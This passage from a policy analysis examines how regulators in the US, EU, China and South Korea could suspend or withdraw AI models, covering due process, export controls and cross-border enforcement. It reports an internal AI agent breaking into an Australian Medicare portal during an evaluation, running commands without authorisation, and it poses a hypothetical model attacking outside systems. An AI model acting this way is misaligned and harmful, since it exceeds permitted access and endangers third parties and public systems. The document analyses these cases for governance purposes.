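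The June order was a fairly mild test of this premise. The models had been out for three days, so few customers can have depended on them, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion LegalTech, a small legal technology company, claimed each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. That is hard to accept after three days of use, but it would be much more credible from a company that had built its product on a model over a year.

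#### Does later review correct errors?

Legion sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel it. According to The Next Web (2026), the company signalled that it would also seek an injunction. Access returned eight days after Legion sued, and the company dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. The law firm had represented Legion. The suit ended without settling whether using a model from abroad counts as an export, so the government could send another company the same kind of letter.

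Other export cases have ended, or nearly ended, in the same way. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot (no longer a live dispute) because the State Department had stopped refusing its licence applications. It also vacated the lower court's judgment. In a 2021 dispute over files for 3D-printed guns, the government argued that the case was moot before the judge could rule on an injunction (US District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, 2023). US courts can still decide a moot case if the dispute is likely to recur and always ends too soon for review, but somebody has to keep the case going, and a customer that has its model back has little reason to pay for that.

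Even a correct judgment may leave the company with its losses. In May 2011 Hamburg's health authorities blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly *E. coli* outbreak. Tests showed within a week that the cucumbers carried a different strain, but demand for vegetables had already collapsed across Europe. The EU paid growers more than €200 million in aid. The US Food and Drug Administration made a similar mistake in 2008, when it warned consumers about tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak that investigators later traced mainly to peppers. American tomato growers sued for compensation and lost in *DiMare Fresh v United States* (2015).

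Both food cases involved public warnings. An AI company would be challenging a binding order, but it would still struggle to recover its full losses. The EU pays damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of law, so an honest mistake made under pressure may not qualify. China's State Compensation Law covers a business's necessary running costs during an unlawful closure, such as wages and rent, but not its lost profits.

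### Weighing a wrong order against a late one

The four premises are easier to weigh with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *h* the net harm the model would do on each day it stayed online, and *d* the length of a prior hearing in days. Let *c* be the daily cost of suspending a safe model, and *D* the number of days before the authority or a court corrects the mistake. If the hearing would find the truth, acting first is better when:

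*p* × *h* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *D*

Suppose the danger has a one-in-five chance of being real, a hearing would take two days, and a mistaken order would last 19 days, the length of the June suspension. Acting first is then justified only if the danger would do more than 38 times as much harm per day as a wrongful suspension. If the authority suspended the model at once and held the two-day hearing immediately afterwards, a mistaken order would last only two days, and the threshold would fall to four times. The case for acting first therefore depends heavily on how soon the hearing follows.

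The calculation leaves out, among other things, harm that nobody can price and the chance that officials misjudge *p*. But it explains why ongoing break-ins differ from a suspected weakness. If a model is attacking hospitals, *p* is close to one and the loss from a mistake hardly matters. In June the government had a demonstration in which nobody was hurt, and Anthropic's evidence about other models suggested that the added danger was small.

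Regulators can also err by waiting. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. That December, the agency estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. China and the EU then grounded the aircraft before the United States did, without waiting for proof that the crashes had a shared cause. The American ban lasted 20 months, which shows that an emergency order can remain in force long after the emergency procedure ends, sometimes for good reason.

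### One incident and four authorities

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, several governments learn that a hosted model has been breaking into outside computer systems during ordinary commercial use. Nobody asked it to, and the break-ins are continuing. The developer has closed the accounts involved but refuses to take the model offline.

The timeline also assumes that the model is on sale in all four places through a company that the authority can reach, that it meets every size threshold, and that there are no public holidays. It assumes too that South Korea's grace period has ended and that the AI Kill Switch Act has become law with its rules in force. The largest assumption is that the Commission, the CAC and the Korean ministry can each point to a breach of duty where their law requires one. The break-ins alone might not prove a breach.

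| Authority | By hour 48 (Wednesday) | By day 10 (Thursday of the second week) | By day 30 (Wednesday of the fifth week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Restriction or withdrawal after a two-day hearing, or with none if urgency makes one impossible | The same; an ordinary hearing period would have two working days left | Restriction or withdrawal after an ordinary hearing, possible from day 15 |
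| CAC | Emergency measures under the Cybersecurity Law; suspension, if it does not count as a penalty | Suspension as a penalty from day 8, if the company has not asked for a hearing | Suspension as a penalty after a hearing |
| South Korea's ministry | Suspension order without prior comments, if public safety urgently requires it | The ordinary ten-day comment period ends | Suspension order after ordinary comments, possible from day 11 |
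| US secretary, under the bill | Any proportionate order, up to a full shutdown, from Monday | The order stays in force; reconsideration has ended | The order stays in force |

All four authorities could plausibly stop the model by Wednesday. The US secretary would have the clearest authority, because the bill requires neither a prior hearing nor a breach. The Korean entries are based on the general law on administrative procedure, which normally gives a company at least ten days to comment but makes an exception when public safety requires urgent action.

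The dates assume that each authority gives notice on Monday and that periods under the European Commission's implementing regulation start on the next working day. None of the four laws sets a deadline for the authority to act, so each authority could also take no action for a month.

If the order came on Monday morning, the company's first fixed deadline is Wednesday, when the US bill's 48 hours to petition for reconsideration run out. By then it could also have asked the appeals court in Washington to suspend the order, the General Court in Luxembourg to do the same in the EU, and the Chinese regulator to hold a hearing. In South Korea it has 90 days to sue and can ask the court to pause the order in the meantime. Preparing all this in two days would be difficult even for a large company and probably impossible for a small one.

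The US secretary would have decided the company's petition by day 10. The company would have had until day 7 to demand a hearing in China. If it asked on day 7, the hearing could take place no earlier than the middle of the third week, because the regulator must announce it seven working days ahead.

On day 30, the ordinary deadlines for going to court would still be open in all four places. The company would very likely have asked for an urgent suspension of each order, but judges there have no fixed deadline for ruling on such a request. The orders have no maximum length either, though a Korean one should end when the violation does. A mistaken order could therefore last far longer than the 19 days in June without anybody breaking a time limit.

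The timeline changes if only the company knows about the break-ins. The US bill would give it 15 days to report them, until Tuesday of the third week, and EU law sets no number of days. Shortening the time allowed for reporting might prevent more harm than shortening the hearing, and it wouldn't limit the company's right to answer.

### Safeguards that leave room for speed

The simplest safeguard is a narrower order. Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, the secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. In the Monday case, the first order could cut off the model's ability to act on outside systems but leave text conversations running.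 That would stop the break-ins and still let a hospital get its records summarised.

A partial order works only if officials know which function is causing the harm. They may not know at first, and the developer may not either. A full stop for a day or two is then easier to defend, provided the authority narrows the order as soon as the facts allow.

Shutting down a model completely does less damage if customers can fall back to an earlier one. Anthropic now does this for individual requests, with the older Opus 4.8 answering when a new filter blocks something sent to Fable 5. A provider could send all traffic to an older version in the same way. However, the older version may have the same fault. Customers' software may also behave differently with it, so hospitals and banks would have to test the switch before an emergency. Providers would also have to pay to keep old models running, which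 seems reasonable for customers that cannot tolerate an interruption.

**Automatic expiry** means the authority must justify its order again to extend it. When a US federal court issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order lasts at most 14 days, and the court can extend it once for the same period if there is good cause. In 2004, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter version for national emergencies, under which emergency powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them by increasingly large majorities.

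Renewal can become a formality, especially if the authority renews its own order. American presidents must renew national emergencies every year, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. An expiry date therefore works best if someone independent decides whether to extend the order.

In *Barry v Barchi* (1979), the US Supreme Court accepted that officials could suspend a racehorse trainer's licence before a full hearing, but found the law unconstitutional because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. In *FDIC v Mallen* (1988), the same court accepted a possible wait of 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank official, whom a grand jury had already indicted. That wait would be much too long for an AI model, because no grand jury would have examined the evidence for restricting it and a newer model may have replaced it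 by the time of the ruling.

California officials have proposed a power with several of these safeguards. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a state report of 16 November 2026 recommends immediate shutdown orders on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order. The proposal needs legislation to take effect.

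The California plan would let developers ask a court for a temporary injunction, so the company would still have to start the case. A better rule would require the authority to seek a judge's confirmation within about a week or let the order lapse. The company would get written reasons quickly, because the authority would need them for the judge. The government also could not wait for a small customer to run out of money. Judges may defer too readily to officials who cite national security, and they would need technical advisers and closed sessions to examine secret evidence. But even a deferential judge could ask whether other models could do the same, which was the main factual question in June.

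## How far a foreign order reaches a US-developed model

In June 2026 the US government was able to take Fable 5 away from users in every country because its developer is an American company. To get the same result, a regulator in Brussels or Beijing would need a law that covers what the developer does, the power to order it to act outside the regulator's territory, and some way to make it obey or pay a penalty if it refuses. The EU AI Act covers many foreign companies, but a withdrawal under it would probably apply only inside the EU, and the Commission would struggle to enforce anything beyond that.

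### Which foreign providers the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established and wherever its servers and training run are located. For AI systems, the Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use a system's output, but that clause does not mention models. If a consultancy in Boston uses a chatbot to write a report for a client in Milan, the rules on systems may therefore apply to the chatbot, while a developer that has kept the underlying model out of the EU has no duties for that model.

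A developer can also become a provider in the EU without any European customers. Suppose it supplies a model to another American company, which builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines generally treat the developer as the model's provider. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that sold the product there is treated as the provider instead.

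A provider from outside the EU must appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative established in the Union before placing a model on the Union market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Friedl (2025) notes that the EU's laws on privacy, online platforms and medical devices contain similar duties, which give people in Europe someone they can easily reach. The representative checks that the provider has done its paperwork, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, gives the AI Office information and cooperates with it. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the provider.

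The EU AI Act's article on representatives requires the representative only to verify that the model complies with EU rules, so a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu overstates the role when it makes the representative responsible for "ensuring" compliance. The representative has no control over the weights and cannot switch the model off. Article 101 of the Act allows fines against providers and does not mention representatives.

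If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the mandate and tell the AI Office. The notice alerts the Commission, but ending the mandate removes the Commission's contact in Europe just as a dispute begins. The provider would then have to appoint another representative or be in breach of Article 54 as well.

### Withdrawal in the EU or worldwide

Article 93 allows the Commission to request a model's withdrawal but does not specify where. The most natural reading is that the request covers only the EU, because the Act defines "making available on the market" as supply on the Union market, and both restriction and withdrawal depend on that phrase. The definition of recall is less clear, because it covers disabling a product that deployers already have and does not mention the Union market. Proportionality also supports limiting the request to the EU, since the Commission can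 hardly justify cutting off users in Brazil if cutting off European users protects Europeans.

The harder case is a model that endangers Europeans from outside Europe, such as an agent on an American server that attacks hospitals in Spain. Closing the model to European customers would not stop the attack. The Commission might then argue that only a worldwide withdrawal would work. Two judgments from autumn 2019 would be the obvious starting point for that argument.

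*Google v CNIL* arose after the French data protection authority ordered Google to remove links about certain people from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its European versions, and the authority fined it €100,000. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. It noted that many countries do not recognise a right to have such links removed, and that the EU legislature had not clearly chosen to extend the right beyond the Union. Google still had to remove the links across the EU and prevent, or at least seriously discourage, users there from finding them through other versions. EU law did not prohibit worldwide removal, so a national authority could still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

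Nine days later the Court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, in which an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to take down a post insulting her. The Court held that the EU's e-commerce directive did not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, as long as the order respected international law.

Neither judgment settles what the Commission can do about an AI model. Both left room for national authorities and courts to act under national law, but the Commission has only the powers that EU law gives it. *Google v CNIL* is therefore the closer precedent, and it weighs against a worldwide withdrawal because the AI Act, like the law in that case, does not address effects abroad. However, that case involved competing views of privacy and free speech, whereas few governments would defend attacks on their neighbours' hospitals. A court might be more willing to accept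 measures with effects abroad when the danger crosses borders. A request to contain the agent as a mitigation measure would be easier to defend than a request to withdraw the model worldwide.

### Making an American company obey

The Commission can collect a fine inside the EU without much difficulty. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, its decision to fine a company is enforceable in every member state, and national authorities check only that the document is genuine. Bailiffs could then seize the company's bank accounts or money European customers owe it. A subsidiary, such as OpenAI's in Ireland, is legally a separate company, so the Commission would be wise to address its decision to the subsidiary as well if it had grounds to. A small American developer that sells only through another company's cloud may have little in Europe to seize.

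US courts would probably not help enforce a foreign order. Under a rule that Chief Justice John Marshall stated in *The Antelope* (1825), the courts of one country do not enforce another's penal laws. Many US states have adopted a uniform statute on recognising foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and penalties, and a European Commission decision isn't a court judgment anyway.

A US court could block enforcement of a foreign order to take a model offline. In June 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. That November, at Google's request, a federal judge in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States because it conflicted with an American law shielding online intermediaries. That law may not protect an AI developer, because its model generates its own answers, but the developer could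 make a free speech argument instead.

Complying with a foreign order can create legal risk in the United States. In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned large technology companies that they might break American consumer law if they censored Americans, or weakened their privacy, to satisfy a foreign government. The warning would probably not apply to a model withdrawn for safety reasons. The question would not arise if a company were asked to remove a model only from Europe, because Americans would keep their access.

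### China blocks services that have already left

Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the authorities block a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules. Network operators can falsify the answer when a user's device looks up the site's address, drop traffic to known servers, or cut connections that name a banned site. Blocking works without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. In this respect it is stronger than an Article 93 request, which depends on the provider to act.

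But blocking the main American models adds little, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, even if they operate elsewhere. Regulators are left with a grey market of resellers and relay sites, like the studio in Chongqing that sold access to ChatGPT. Chinese police can act against these sellers, and the developer usually wants them closed too.

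Because the developer sells nothing in China, China also has little leverage over it. China's amended Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities freeze the assets of foreign organisations that endanger the country's network security and cause serious consequences. That could apply if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, but a company that earns nothing in China will probably have few assets there to freeze.

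### What gets past a geographic block

To withdraw a hosted model from one region, the developer filters users by network address, billing details and phone number. Users can get around the first check with a VPN and the second with a foreign payment card. *Google v CNIL* requires a company to at least seriously discourage users from getting around a regional block, and that standard would be sensible for AI models too. Most people will not bother to evade a block, but a criminal group that wants the model for an attack will, so a regional withdrawal protects Europeans better from accidents in ordinary use than from deliberate misuse.

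Business software leaves a larger gap. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the US order could apply to requests sent indirectly, through internal tools, autonomous agents or systems that switch to the newest model automatically. An EU withdrawal would raise the same problem. A firm in Lyon might use customer-service software from an American vendor, whose servers in Virginia send each question to the withdrawn model. The developer would see only an American customer. It could forbid the vendor to serve Europeans with that model, but if the vendor served them anyway, the vendor might then be the provider, and the Commission would have to make a separate request to it.

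A provider that carries out a European request would also have to close access through every cloud company that sells its model. When the US controls ended, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform first and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

If a model's weights are public, people in any country can keep running their copies after it is withdrawn from the European market. Withdrawal also would not stop a training run in Texas or the developer's internal use of the model. The Commission can influence training and internal use only indirectly, because a provider that wants to sell the finished model in the EU must assess and reduce the risks of developing it. A developer that never intends to sell the model there has no such reason to comply.

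### An intrusion without a product launch

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

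OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal was an old, separate system used mainly by researchers.

An order to withdraw ChatGPT from the Australian market would not have stopped the agent involved in the Medicare portal incident, because it was an internal agent that OpenAI had not launched in Australia or anywhere else. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports the company's explanation that it was running an internal evaluation.

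The Australian government could not respond to the intrusion at first because it did not know about it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but notified the government only on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. The notice went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive of his "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and the government began an investigation. It is now considering a dedicated AI safety law for 2027.

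Existing criminal law is poorly suited to such a case. Australia's Criminal Code covers unauthorised access to restricted data even when the offender is abroad, if the result occurs in Australia. But the offender must have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". A conviction would also only punish the company for past conduct, and would not shut down the models.

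The EU would be little better placed to act if an agent broke into a similar portal in Europe, unless the same model was already on sale there. This kind of internal use would probably not count as placing the model on the market, because reading aggregate health statistics hardly affects people's rights. For intrusions like this one, a duty to report incidents within days would help a foreign government more than a power to withdraw products, although the government would still need a way to make the developer comply.

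### The developer's home state

The US government has more power over American developers than any foreign regulator has, because their executives, staff and servers are mostly within US jurisdiction. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic publicly objected to the Commerce Department's order of 12 June but complied the same evening.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the department's letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The letter required a licence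 for every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a broad requirement on these grounds.

The department had to treat a question sent to a hosted model as an export, which is a weak argument. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. Harvard Law Review also draws a comparison with ordinary software, for which the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the version that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

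The department's best reply is that foreign rivals can copy many of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The reply is doubtful, according to the Harvard Law Review, because object code can also be laboriously copied. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein had called the framework "facially plausible" in Lawfare.

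Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export bureau, may have further weakened the order's legal basis in July, when he told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Section 4817 provides for controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. The department could answer that an earlier process had already covered advanced AI, or that an urgent letter to one company needs no separate review.

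Despite these doubts, users abroad lost both models at once, with no notice from a government they had not elected. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, and Mayer Brown reports that Anthropic could then supply Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Partners in other countries were still waiting for it when the controls ended on 30 June.

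The controls ended by agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lists Anthropic's commitments to find and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of these and future models. Anthropic separately promised designated officials early access to its most capable models and computing power for testing them. No foreign regulator has obtained comparable commitments by cutting off a model. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, so even without issuing an order, Washington influenced which foreigners could use a second company's model.

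| Use of a US-developed model | European Commission | Chinese regulators | US export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, inside the authority's territory | Can request withdrawal and fine a refusal | Can block the service | Cover foreign nationals only, though everyone lost access in June |
| Hosted service, in other countries | Probably outside its power | Outside their power | Covered, if remote access is an export |
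| Internal use in the United States | Doubtful | Outside their power | Cover foreign staff |
| Copies already downloaded | Little practical effect | Can suspend services offered to the mainland public | Probably none, since the rules exempt published software |

Export controls are also an odd way to pursue safety, because they restrict foreigners but leave American citizens free to use the same model. Legally, the June order did nothing to restrict dangerous American users. If Anthropic had had a reliable way to check nationality, it could have complied by cutting off foreigners and continuing to sell to Americans.

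### Does market access give Brussels worldwide influence?

Companies often follow EU rules worldwide, even where the law doesn't require it, because the European market is too valuable to leave and running two versions of a product costs more than running one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for this. Europe is a large market for AI. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function alone had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025.

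How far an EU order reaches depends on whether the company can separate its European business from the rest. For many of the AI Act's duties it can't do so cheaply, because a developer trains a frontier model once, tests it once and protects one set of weights. Better security to comply with EU rules therefore also protects everyone else. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the EU's Code of Practice, though Soares notes that Meta has not and that X signed only the safety and security chapter. But if the EU orders a withdrawal, a company can switch off a hosted service there and keep it running in other countries. The Commission thus has more worldwide influence over how companies build models than over whether they sell them.

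Developers have two fairly easy ways to limit even that influence. One is to release late in Europe. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU about 12 weeks later. Delay lets a developer see how a product behaves before exposing it to European regulators, but it also loses European customers to rivals, and a few months can be much of the time that a model is the newest.

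A developer can also limit an order's effect to one region by offering a separate version or licence there. In September 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama 3.2 models from people and companies based in the EU, but let them use the text-only models. A developer could similarly answer a Commission request by adding a filter for European users only, since filters are easy to vary by region. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability is expensive, and a company that had paid for it would have little reason to keep selling the dangerous version elsewhere, unless customers valued that ability.

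The United States can put trade pressure on foreign regulators. Soares reports that after the European Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US trade representative can impose tariffs and other restrictions in response to foreign practices that burden American commerce. In December 2025 the trade representative's office named European companies that could face such measures, including the French AI developer Mistral. Cyprus Mail describes similar friction with Australia over that country's ban on social media for children and its other rules for technology companies.

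Such threats sometimes succeed. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has been harder to sway. The Commission went on to fine both X and Google, though their products stayed on sale. Withdrawing a leading American model would provoke Washington more than a fine and also hurt the European companies that use it, so the Commission would need strong evidence and probably the backing of the larger member states. In a dispute, it could at least point out that the US government had itself cut Europeans off from Fable 5.
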